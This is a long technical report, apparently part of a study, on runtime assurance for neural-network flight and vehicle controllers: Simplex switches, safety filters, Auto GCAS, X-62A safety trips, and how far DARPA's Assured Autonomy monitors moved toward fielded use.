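The US Navy routinely replenishes ships at sea, but published accounts of the Vanderbilt, Aurora and Saab projects name DARPA as the funder, not the Office of Naval Research or Naval Air Systems Command. The Navy's stated role in LINC was to help DARPA and the Army choose the military system for the final phase.

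## Air Force research on safety filters for neural network controllers

The Air Force was studying run-time assurance years before DARPA launched Assured Autonomy. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) surveyed the available methods and what was missing. Xenofon Koutsoukos later led Vanderbilt's work on novelty detection for Assured Autonomy. Collins Aerospace listed the study alongside the ASTM standard when it presented its own architecture.

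The study traced run-time assurance to work by Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, as early as 2002, on advanced flight controls. A decade later, autonomous vehicles still had no common framework that engineers could implement, so the study asked four questions:

- Which algorithms can guarantee safe limits?
- How can those algorithms run on the vehicle and switch controllers safely?
- How can designers be sure that all of this software meets its deadlines?
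- How can model-based design and simulation shorten the work?

In one example from the study, two aircraft are on converging paths, and a conflict occurs if they come within five miles of each other. One aircraft can hold its course or turn left or right by a fixed angle. For each choice, software computes the set of relative positions that lead to a conflict. Positions in all three sets are unsafe whatever the aircraft does, so a monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches one.

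Later Air Force work added detail to parts of the framework. Gross, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control System*, proved that the backup controller and switch of a small satellite would never break a set of rules about its actuators' limits. Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) worked with people from the FAA and NASA on *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, which concerns small aircraft. The slides *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describe a laboratory-funded project that extended Simplex to several recovery controllers.

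By 2023, Kerianne Hobbs was safe autonomy and space lead in the laboratory's Autonomy Capability Team, according to Castrejon (2023) in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*. Hobbs was lead author of the run-time assurance tutorial cited earlier. The group's papers focus on safety filters for neural network controllers.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The fielded precedent for these safety filters is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved an unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016. It contains no machine learning. The untrusted controller is the human pilot, and the backup controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g.

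As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began that manoeuvre now. It compares the path with a stored map of the terrain, with a buffer added. If the two meet, the system takes control and returns it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The designers also had to decide how late the system could start a recovery. They measured this as "time available", which is zero when the recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, a recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

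An example shows how low that is. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second over flat ground, with its wings level. If the 5g pull takes effect at once and the speed stays constant, the aircraft loses about 135 metres before it levels out. It is descending at 100 metres per second, so it drops another 150 metres in 1.5 seconds. The system should therefore wait until the aircraft is below about 285 metres. A real recovery needs more height because rolling level and building up to 5g take time.

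The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues say this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that pilots would probably turn it off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

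The system shows that a monitor can overrule an untrusted controller on an operational fighter, but it is weaker evidence that the same approach would work with neural networks. Pilots seldom fly at the ground by mistake, whereas a badly trained network might keep pushing against the same limit for minutes at a time. This could trigger a 5g pull-up every few seconds, which is one reason to want a gentler form of intervention.

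### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter needs a function h(x) of the vehicle's state x that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The function works like a measure of remaining margin. At each moment the filter receives the network's desired command, u_des, and solves a small optimisation problem:

u_act = the allowed command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

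Here ḣ is the rate at which h would change under command u, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The first part keeps u as close as possible to the network's command. The second part limits how fast the vehicle may use up its margin, letting h fall quickly only while the margin is large. When h reaches zero, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0, so h can't fall further and the vehicle stays in the safe set.

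The car approaching a wall makes a convenient example again. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, v its speed, and a the strongest braking available. The margin is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

With d = 30 metres, v = 10 metres per second and a = 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so h = 5. Let u be the commanded acceleration, negative for braking. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

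ḣ = −v − (v/a)u = −10 − 5u

With α = 1 per second, the condition is −10 − 5u + 5 ≥ 0, so u can be at most −1. If the network commands a constant speed (u = 0), the nearest permitted command is to brake at 1 metre per second squared, half the car's full braking. The filter would leave a command to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared unchanged.

If the network keeps commanding a constant speed, h shrinks exponentially, and the braking rises to about 1.6 metres per second squared after one second and 1.8 after two. It never has to exceed 2, because full braking always satisfies the condition when h is zero or more. Designers have to establish this property for every filter, because without it the vehicle could reach a state in which no available command satisfies the condition.

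### Compared with switching to a backup controller

The table assumes that the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the network commands it to hold that speed. A Simplex switch in the same car would not intervene at 30 metres. It would apply full braking half a second later, at 25 metres, though a real switch would act slightly earlier to allow for the time between checks. The value of α determines how much earlier than the switch a filter intervenes.

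| Design | Distance at which it first intervenes | Braking it requires at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, α = 0.5 | 45 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| Filter, α = 1 | 35 m | 1 m/s² |
| Filter, α = 2 | 30 m | 0 (about to intervene) |
| Switch to full braking | 25 m | 0 |

The filter takes away some of the network's freedom early, but makes the ride smoother. A switch can also chatter. Full braking restores the margin, the switch returns control to the network, the network speeds up again, and the switch trips again. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out actuators and annoy passengers. Designers can prevent it by latching the switch, which keeps the backup in control until another condition is met. Auto GCAS latches until the aircraft is on a clear path.

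Hobbs and colleagues compared two switches and two filters in a simulation of this problem, with a controller that always demanded full acceleration. All four gave the vehicle similar room to operate, though the α term made the filters slightly more cautious. Filters generally need more computing than switches, but the simplest kind needs no backup controller because the optimisation itself finds the safe command.

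The hard part is then finding h. For the car, h includes the braking term v²/(2a) so that its rate of change depends on the command u. With the simpler choice h = d, the rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u, so the filter has nothing to adjust until the car has already moved. Finding h for a car takes a line of algebra, but for an aircraft with many state variables it may be impossible to write a good h by hand.

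As with a Simplex monitor, the designer can use a backup manoeuvre to define the safe set. The filter simulates that manoeuvre from the current state and chooses the command closest to the neural network's original one that still keeps the simulated path safe. The prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

Safety filters have worked on real machines with simple motion. The Robotarium is a laboratory where outside users upload code to drive a group of small wheeled robots. Its operators can't check every program, so a filter adjusts the commands to keep the robots from colliding. Neural network controllers pose a similar problem because they are also hard to check, but a collision between small laboratory robots does little damage.

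### A neural network flying in formation

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines what could go wrong in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by trial and error would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, while a filter would keep the wingman at a safe distance from the lead and inside the test range. One aim was to test such a filter on a full-scale aircraft for the first time.

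The researchers used a method that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw every controller, including the pilots, and every signal between them. For each signal, they ask whether it would be dangerous to send it, omit it, send it early or late, or continue it for too long. They then write requirements to prevent each dangerous case. This catches problems that arise even when every component works as designed.

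The resulting design has three layers of protection around the network:

- The filter adjusts commands that would bring the wingman too close to the lead or take it out of the permitted airspace.
- An envelope protection monitor checks the aircraft's own state, such as its speed, its load and the angle at which it meets the air. It disconnects both the network and the filter if a limit is broken.
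- A safety pilot watches everything and can take over at any time.

The layers can interfere with each other. If the filter turns hard to avoid the lead, the turn might exceed the envelope monitor's limits, and the monitor would then disconnect the filter mid-manoeuvre. The filter therefore has to work inside those limits, and the analysis did not determine how large a buffer that would require.

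Several of the requirements cover situations that the filter's mathematical guarantee does not. The guarantee holds only if the wingman is in a safe state when the engineer turns the system on. The team decided that the interface should check this, and tell the pilot, before any new boundary reached the filter. Boundaries may change only while the pilot is flying. If the filter fails to produce an output, control has to pass to the pilot automatically.

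The designers left other rules out of the filter. Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail and fly no higher than the lead, so that the pilot can see it. It should also not linger in the lead's jet wash. Briefly breaking one of these rules may be harmless, so the designers planned to train the network to respect them and leave enforcement to the pilot's judgement. The pilot would have to know that the filter did not enforce them.

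The wingman would learn the lead's position from reports the lead transmits. The analysis calls for both aircraft to check that the reported values are reasonable, and for a contingency plan if a report is missing or wrong. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues acknowledge that writing those plans is a substantial job. They leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and unnecessary interventions to be set later. The paper thoroughly lists what such a test would need but contains no flight results.

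### An argument for military airworthiness

Even a filter that performs well has to satisfy an airworthiness authority. The criteria for US military aircraft are in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, including Hobbs, asked whether a neural network with a filter could meet these criteria.

The handbook implicitly assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly. Rowanhill and colleagues write the usual reasoning as

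C ∧ V ∴ P

which means that if the controller has the required properties (C) and the vehicle does too (V), then the aircraft is safe and airworthy (P). With a neural network, nobody can establish C. Adding a filter changes the reasoning to

C′ ∧ R ∧ V′ ∴ P

where C′ and V′ are simpler sets of properties and R is a set of properties of the filter. The hope is that these three sets together are easier to verify than the original C and V.

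The researchers reviewed sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and found two criteria that would be hard for a complex neural network to meet by the listed methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazardous events. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the processing system. For both, they wrote an assurance argument as an alternative to those methods. The argument has three claims: every command passes through the filter, the filter releases only commands that satisfy the safety constraints, and the constraints and their h functions are correct.

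The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Mathematical proofs and analyses form the largest group, with 11 items. Much of the rest concerns whether the models and simulations can be trusted. To show that one h function is correct, for example, engineers need a reviewed model of how the vehicle moves, limits on the disturbances it will meet, known delays in the controls, and tests of unusual cases.

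Few items on this list concern the network itself, so an applicant could retrain it without redoing most of the evidence. But the argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. Rowanhill and colleagues also ran out of time to analyse other important sections, including 4 (systems) and 6 (control behaviour). Their architecture was abstract and not based on a particular aircraft, so a future applicant would still have to collect all the evidence and persuade the authority to accept it.

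### Several constraints on one spacecraft

Their argument also requires that the filter be able to satisfy all its constraints at once. This is difficult with separate backup controllers. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, they may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary while doing so. A filter can look for a single command that prevents both, if one exists.

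McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated satellite about the size of a large shoebox. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* covers only the satellite's rotation, which three spinning wheels control. The filter had six kinds of constraint:

- The inspection sensor must point at least 40 degrees away from the Sun.
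- The antenna must face the Earth.
- One side of the satellite must stay below 10°C.
- The battery must keep at least 1 kilojoule of energy.
- The satellite must turn no faster than 1 degree per second about each axis.
- The wheels must stay below their maximum speed.

These constraints can conflict, since turning the solar panel toward the Sun to charge the battery might turn the antenna away from the Earth. The team therefore made the antenna constraint soft. The filter could violate it, but the penalty was so large that it would do so only when no other solution existed. This was sensible because a satellite needs to communicate with the ground only at certain times.

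Finding a good h is again difficult for the battery. The natural margin is the energy left above the minimum, but when the panel faces away from the Sun, a small rotation brings in no extra power, so this margin doesn't indicate which way to turn. The researchers had to add the Sun's angle to the formula.

They ran 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each from random starting states inside the limits, with a 5% buffer. In 98.32% of them, the satellite broke none of the hard constraints. Of the other 84 runs, 49 broke more than one constraint, and 43 broke the Sun limit. Failures were more common when two of the wheels started near their top speed, which left them little capacity to turn the satellite.

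If the guarantee had been valid, there would have been no failures, because the simulation had no disturbances and gave the filter exact measurements. Most likely, some starting states satisfied each constraint individually, but no sequence of commands from those states could satisfy all the constraints together. When the optimisation found no solution, the software passed on the original command unchanged. That was acceptable in a simulation, but a real satellite would need a better fallback.

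The 5,000 runs also had no primary controller, so the filter started from a command to do nothing. In a separate run, the team used a deliberately aggressive conventional controller. Without the filter, the satellite exceeded its turning limits within seconds and drained its battery below the minimum. With the filter, it broke only the soft antenna constraint. Neither test involved a neural network. In principle this doesn't matter, because the filter works the same way with any controller, but an active controller can push the satellite into difficult states more often than an idle one.

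### What protected the X-62A

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. For DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, four companies flew their algorithms on the aircraft over a 17-hour period in early December 2022, as Trimble reported in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*. The program progressed to live dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023.

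The main safeguard the school describes is a system that switches off the experimental controller. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine learning but did not change the trips.

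Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, called that decision "hugely important" because the controllers were completely unproven. He said the trips protect the aircraft very well, but the pilot has to wait a moment after one because things still seem to be getting worse at first. Every test had a "low risk" rating, meaning no more risk than normal F-16 flying.

This arrangement let the teams change their software quickly. They made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Re-verifying the whole aircraft after each change would have been very slow. The pilots built up gradually from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks. In those attacks the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is little more than a second apart if that was their closing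 speed.

If the trips worked as Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe, they could not have managed that separation alone. In their account, the X-62A's envelope monitor checks the aircraft's own motion and control surfaces, while the safety pilot backs up collision avoidance. The dogfights therefore support the Simplex approach with a skilled human as the backup controller. They provide little evidence about an aircraft with nobody on board, and these accounts of them don't credit a safety filter.

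Work on the X-62A has continued with Have Remy, a project in which students at the school helped develop an AI that evades missiles (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, 2026). Lockheed Martin said the project proved that people can safely monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. The company's statement gives no figures for how often a safeguard intervened.

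### What a filter cannot correct

Like a Simplex monitor, a filter depends on accurate measurements. Suppose a camera network reports 40 metres when the wall is 30 metres away. The filter then computes h = 15 instead of 5 and would allow the car to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. If the error stays at 10 metres, the filter will brake the car to stop 10 metres beyond the real wall, so the car could hit the wall at up to 6.3 metres per second.

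Auto GCAS has integrity checks for this reason. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit, which must not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Such checks can catch a dead sensor or an absurd reading, but they are less likely to catch a plausible error from a neural network that processes camera images.

To allow for errors in the vehicle model, a designer can use a robust filter, which requires the safety condition to hold for every disturbance in a stated range. Suppose that range includes a 2% downhill slope, which accelerates the car by about 0.2 metres per second squared. The car's maximum deceleration then falls from 2 metres per second squared to 1.8. At 30 metres, the robust filter would brake at 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 1. This keeps the car safe on the slope but makes it slower everywhere else, and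 the filter would still fail on a 5% slope.

A filter also doesn't ensure that the vehicle completes its mission. If a wingman's assigned position is 80 metres from the lead but its filter enforces a separation of 100 metres, the wingman will stay safely at the boundary and never complete the formation. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues count mission failure itself as an accident, partly because a failed test has to be flown again, which exposes the pilots to more risk.

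Training a network together with its filter might reduce conflicts between them, since the network would learn which commands the filter allows. The network might also learn to depend on the filter and fly worse without it. Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to combine the two as an open research question, and the Have Leash plan included flights with networks trained with and without the filter.

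## How far the monitors moved toward fielded use

When DARPA reported the first live tests in January 2020, Neema cautioned that important work remained before real-world deployment. The published schedule left a little over two years for that work.

Research can move into use, or "transition", in at least four ways. A team can publish its monitor as a tool, or a later research program can build on it. A standards body or airworthiness authority can accept the monitor as a way of showing that an aircraft is safe, or a military service can install it on vehicles that its units operate. Assured Autonomy teams published tools, and later research drew on them. There is little evidence that the program affected standards, and none of the accounts discussed here from DARPA, its contractors or the Air Force mentions one of its monitors being installed on a fielded vehicle.

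### The tools from phases 2 and 3

According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the program aimed to produce publicly available tools built into design toolchains for commercial and defense users. DARPA did not promise to equip any vehicle, so the lack of an equipped vehicle is not in itself a failure.

By phase 2, the work had spread across more teams than the phase 1 demonstrations suggested. *Should You Rely on That AI?* (Rogers, Zacharias and colleagues, 2021), a set of panel slides, includes Neema's map of who was building what. The rows on monitors and assurance cases are as follows.

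| Job | Approaches | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Generating monitors automatically | From written specifications; by learning | Collins Aerospace (with Kestrel), Vanderbilt, DOLL, Galois |
| Detecting trouble during operation | Conformal prediction, anomaly detection, confidence estimation | Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Pennsylvania |
| Recovering from it | Game theory, Simplex, contingency logic | DOLL, Galois, Collins Aerospace |
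| Building assurance cases | not listed | SGT, Vanderbilt, Collins Aerospace, Pennsylvania |

The map assigns detection and recovery to separate teams. The division was less strict in practice, since Vanderbilt's simulated BlueROV2 did both later that year. But when a detector is developed without a matching response, someone else still has to work out what the vehicle should do after an alert.

DARPA summarised Assured Autonomy's results in its June 2022 call for proposals for the successor program, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*. It listed verification tools, monitoring tools with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. The abstract of a DARPA presentation, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, adds workshops, a competition for verifying neural networks, and academic publications. These are normal outputs of a productive research program.

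Neither summary gives a figure for monitoring overhead, so it is unclear whether the program met its phase 3 target of 10% of system resources. The teams' own timings aren't enough to tell, because the result depends on what the overhead is measured against. Vanderbilt's faster novelty detector needed 2.2 milliseconds per camera frame on a desktop computer. That is 4.4% of the 50 milliseconds between frames, well within the target, but 56% of the 3.9 milliseconds that the monitored network itself needed. The slower detector, with ten copies per frame, used about 75% of the time between frames and would have missed the target on either measure.

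The portal was still online in September 2026. Its list of tools has 26 entries, with one tool listed twice. Eight entries are in the formal verification category, but only one is in "Confidence Estimation and Monitoring". That tool uses a method called predictive coding to quantify a machine-learning model's uncertainty. "Recovery and Resilience" has two entries, Vanderbilt's ReSonAte and an architecture for high-assurance autonomy.

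The headings understate the work on monitors, because several more are filed elsewhere:

- A monitoring language whose description matches NASA's Copilot is under "Integrated Tools".
- A tool that combines HRL's ModelPlex checks with reachability analysis is under "Formal Verification". It monitors a learned path-following controller and recovers from unsafe commands.
- Two tools that build "shields", which restrict what a learned controller may do, are under "Other Technologies", as is an anomaly detector for processes that change over time.

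On a generous count, about ten of the 25 tools help monitor or override a system in operation. The others mostly help engineers before the system is used. This is a reasonable balance for a program that wanted assurance at both stages, but the portal has few finished monitors to install.

The most complete package is Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain, which runs in a web browser after the user logs in. Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *ALC Toolchain* describes behaviour trees for handling contingencies, safety cases linked to the design models and their evidence, and a demonstration based on the BlueROV2. CPS-VO's *ALC Toolchain*, a page on the platform that hosts the toolchain, credits DARPA's program. An engineer can therefore study a worked example from design to recovery, but would still have to collect new training data, set new alarm thresholds and test the monitor on the vehicle's own computer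 to use the method on another submersible.

According to the briefing's abstract, DARPA had released the toolbox to researchers but only planned to release it through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was then the Pentagon's central office for AI. The planned release would have brought the tools closer to the people who buy and test military systems.

### What the successor program was meant to fix

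In its 2022 call, DARPA acknowledged two remaining problems. The new tools found defects in neural networks faster, but engineers could repair those defects only by retraining, which might not remove them. Monitoring and recovery kept a vehicle safe, but a network that often failed in unfamiliar conditions would trigger the fallback so frequently that the vehicle could not complete its mission.

The program's own experiments support both complaints. Retraining never fixed TaxiNet's problem at the runway crossing. Vanderbilt's label monitor rejected nearly half the inputs from its wall-following robot, so a vehicle that stopped at every rejection would get little done.

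Even a much better network could have this problem on a long mission. Suppose a reconnaissance flight has 20 legs, and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of triggering the fallback on each one. Only 36% of flights (0.95²⁰) would finish without an interruption. Improving the monitor can remove false alarms, but reducing justified alarms requires a network that fails less often.

ANSR's proposed remedy was to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, equations or short programs. DARPA sketched a training scheme that alternates between two steps. First the network adjusts its weights to fit the data, then software searches for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations of motion, that reproduces the same data. The steps repeat until the symbolic description stops changing. In operation, the system's answer must agree with both the network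 and the symbolic description.

A hybrid system might let a taxiing aircraft keep moving after a bad position estimate. Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 1 metre from the centreline and, a tenth of a second later, 4 metres from it. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft can move at most half a metre in that time. A network that processes each picture separately cannot detect the inconsistency. A hybrid system could use the equation of motion to reject the second estimate and continue taxiing, whereas a monitor might command a stop.

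DARPA cited two early results. In one, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were and which way they faced, and accuracy was 30–40% above the baseline in several cases. In the other, a learned controller that included a small, verifiable program avoided crashes in an environment it had not encountered. The second result came from the paper that introduced Revel, one of the shield tools on the Assured Autonomy portal. This is probably the clearest example of the program's work contributing to later research.

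DARPA acknowledged that the hand-written rules in the hybrid approach are often incomplete in unanticipated situations and work poorly with noisy data from cameras and other sensors. Its example was Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that contains tens of millions of rules and is still inadequate for many real tasks. In the taxiing example, the equation helps only with sudden jumps, because if the network's error grew slowly, each estimate would be consistent with the one before.

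In the planned test, an aircraft would map activity in a crowded city without human help while carrying a payload that it could release only with a human supervisor's approval. DARPA wanted strong guarantees of both collision avoidance and mission performance, but Assured Autonomy's monitors mostly dealt with collision avoidance.

Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* reports that DARPA selected teams to explore the hybrid designs, with Alvaro Velasquez as program manager. The best measure of their success would be how often a hybrid system needs its fallback compared with an ordinary network on the same mission. Better accuracy alone might not resolve the original complaint, because a few errors at critical moments could still interrupt most flights. Learning Introspective Control, which DARPA had launched a year earlier, instead let the controller adapt to damage.

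### Standards and the problem of testing a monitor

Influencing a standard would be an important kind of transition, since many aircraft can use a single accepted method. However, ASTM F3269 mostly influenced Assured Autonomy, rather than the reverse. The standard's first edition appeared in 2017, before the program began, and Collins Aerospace then designed its taxiing architecture to follow it. This provided a worked example of the standard applied to a neural network, which may have helped the people revising it, but it does not show that the program's results changed the text.

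A Collins Aerospace biography says that Cofer had served on SC-205, the committee of the aviation standards body RTCA that produced the current version of DO-178 in 2011. He brought certification expertise to the program, but that is not evidence that the program led to a new certification rule.

Civil rules also matter to the military because military procurement refers to civil certification processes, according to the Collins team's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. A monitor that civil authorities don't accept may therefore face the same objection on a military aircraft.

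Testing is a separate obstacle. The Pentagon's operational test office evaluates weapons before decisions to produce and field them. At the January 2021 panel, its chief scientist, Greg Zacharias, said that the office was already receiving test plans that included partially autonomous components and was working on interim guidelines for them. He described existing certification methods as mostly manual, subjective and specialised. He also warned in his slides that real-time safety monitors create their own testing demands.

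To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1% of failures, testers need to see it catch about 300 failures in a row. The best retrained version of TaxiNet left the runway in 0.6% of simulated runs, so collecting 300 such failures would take about 50,000 runs. Testing the monitor takes longer as the network improves, because failures become rarer. Testers can save time by causing failures deliberately, as Collins did with its badly trained networks, but then they learn only how well the monitor catches the failures they thought of.

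Monitors that check only the aircraft's position or motion have the best prospects of approval, partly because engineers can analyse them without waiting for the network to fail. Engineers can't analyse a novelty detector for camera images in the same way, because its miss rate depends on which unusual images it receives.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, still listed Assured Autonomy among the projects on its website in May 2022. The listing shows that the office knew about the program, but it is not an approval of any monitor and does not mention a weapon system that used one.

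### Boeing's automated taxi tests

In early 2025, Boeing tested two taxiing technologies on a single-engine Cessna Caravan at Moffett Federal Airfield, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California (Boeing, 2025). "Digital taxi" turns air traffic control instructions into text and maps, and "auto taxi" combines those instructions with sensor data to steer the aircraft. The pilots kept their hands largely off the controls as the Caravan taxied up and down a runway.

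The similarities to Assured Autonomy are strong, although the details differ. Boeing ran the program's air platform, whose task was taxiing, and published work from that platform also used a Caravan.

| | Assured Autonomy's taxiing work | 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Follow the runway centreline and avoid obstacles | Follow a taxi route assigned by air traffic control |
| Guidance | A neural network that interprets camera images | Digital instructions, sensors and what Boeing calls advanced systems |
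| Safeguard described | Monitors that can slow or stop the aircraft | Pilots who constantly watch the aircraft |
| Intended use | Uncrewed aircraft at airfields and on aircraft carriers | Commercial jetliners |

Boeing credits both technologies to its Product Development team, and NASA describes the tests as part of its own research on air traffic management. Neither Boeing's article nor NASA's account mentions DARPA or Assured Autonomy. Neither describes a runtime monitor or a neural network steering the aircraft.

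The 2025 tests resemble the program's work, but this evidence doesn't show that they continued it. Some knowledge probably carried over, since Boeing had automated taxiing on the same type of aircraft only a few years earlier. A short company article might also leave out an old research contract. Still, the monitor is the relevant link, and Boeing describes the pilots as doing the monitoring.

The system was also still experimental. Engineers in a trailer transcribed the controller's spoken instructions and sent them to the aircraft, to simulate an airport where controllers issue them digitally. Boeing planned further laboratory and field tests, and said only that it might test the system on a jetliner.

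### The Air Force's 2026 request for mission monitors

The Air Force's current interest is easier to document. On April 16, 2026, it published research topic DAF26BZ01-NV008 for small businesses, with proposals due on June 3. The topic, reproduced in HigherGov's *Runtime Assured Autonomy*, concerns uncrewed aircraft that fly in teams and make decisions together. Its keywords include "combat collaborative aircraft", a reference to the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

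The reasoning is the usual argument for Simplex. The Air Force expects the most advanced autonomy to be difficult or impossible to certify fully, and it expects developers to keep releasing new versions throughout an aircraft's life.

The topic describes two levels of monitoring. At the flight level, the monitor treats the autonomy as a black box and checks whether the aircraft is within its limits on rotation rate, load and angle to the airflow, whether it is inside its assigned airspace, and whether it can fly the path the autonomy has commanded. If any check fails, a simpler controller takes over. The X-62A's safety trips and the Air Force's safety filters already do something similar.

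At the mission level, the monitor must check whether the autonomy chooses sensible routes, gives each task to a suitable aircraft and revises the plan when the weather, the enemy or the commander's orders change. The Air Force asks bidders to concentrate on this level, which goes well beyond most of Assured Autonomy's demonstrations.

Mission decisions are much harder to check because there is often no clear boundary between right and wrong. In one Air Force example, the correct decision is to send the aircraft with the most fuel to the furthest point. Suppose aircraft A has 400 kilograms of fuel, aircraft B has 300, and the furthest point requires 250. If the autonomy sends B, a monitor that applies the fuel rule will report an error. But B has enough fuel, and sending it could be the better choice if A has a damaged radar or a newly discovered missile battery lies on A's route.

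A monitor can check with little computation whether a plan is feasible, in this case by comparing 300 with 250. To check whether the plan is the best one, it needs all the planner's information and has to solve much of the same problem. With ten aircraft and ten tasks, there are 3.6 million possible assignments. A standard algorithm can find the best one quickly if each pairing has a fixed score, but not in general if one aircraft's route affects the danger to another. At that point the monitor becomes a second planner, and someone has to verify it too. Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can define monitors that are easier to verify than the network, and for mission decisions they may often be unable to.

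The Air Force does not want the monitor to shut down autonomy that is responding correctly to an unusual situation. That requires a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor checks a decision every 10 seconds during a two-hour mission, or 720 times. If each check independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, about half of all missions would have at least one. To get that down to 1% of missions, the rate would have to be about one in 72,000 checks. False alarms are also most likely at the worst time, when something has already gone wrong, because that is when unusual but correct decisions are most common.

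The proposed responses raise a further difficulty. The monitor might send the aircraft to circle at a safe point while it clears the autonomy's memory and restarts it. It could also switch to simpler software, order the aircraft home or, as a last resort, ditch it. A restart can help if the software has got into a bad state over time, but the topic is about design errors, and a restarted program with the same error may make the same decision in the same situation. Some of the contested areas the topic mentions may also have no safe place to circle. Handing the lead to another aircraft might not help either, since every aircraft in the team carries its own copy of the mission software. Switching to simpler software is more convincing, provided that software can do enough of the mission to be useful.

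The first phase consists of feasibility studies with initial designs and, optionally, simple desktop simulations. HigherGov lists it as lasting six months to a year. The second phase would align the designs with the Air Force's reference architecture for autonomy and test them in better simulations, then in a real-time software laboratory. Flights would begin in the third phase, on small stand-in drones. Verification for eventual certification would follow.

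The topic is therefore good evidence that the Air Force did not consider mission-level monitoring a solved problem in 2026. It is much weaker evidence about flight-level monitors, which the Air Force may have emphasized less because it considers them better understood. Although "Collaborative Combat Aircraft" is among the keywords, this is a research topic and not a requirement in an acquisition program, so it isn't evidence of what software any of those aircraft carry.

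### Stalled research or adoption out of sight

The research may have stalled before fielding. Four years after the scheduled end of Assured Autonomy, its clearest public results are papers, a website and a successor program, which DARPA introduced by explaining why monitors were not enough. DARPA does publicise transitions when it has them. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, the agency describes plans to move its off-road driving program into military acquisition programs and commercial products, and names two companies, Field AI and Overland AI, that grew out of the research.

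The comparison with RACER is a little unfair, because RACER produced software that drives a vehicle, which a soldier can watch and a company can sell. A monitor is a small part of someone else's product, and when it works well it rarely does anything visible. Military flight software is also mostly out of public view. Even the Air Force's request for feasibility studies is subject to export controls, so a contractor could be using one of the program's methods without any public record.

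The other reading is that the work survived in people and company practice. The best evidence for this comes from Collins Aerospace. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes Collins mission computers for small uncrewed aircraft that work together. An accompanying development platform combines drone software, a system model with formal properties, and seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. The kernel isolates programs so a fault in one cannot corrupt another. A Simplex design needs this isolation because the monitor has to keep running when the untrusted controller crashes.

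Cofer's 2025 project is about secure computing, not monitoring neural networks. He had led work on monitors, but this project applies formal methods to uncrewed aircraft, as he had also done before and during the program. It does not amount to adoption of the monitors.

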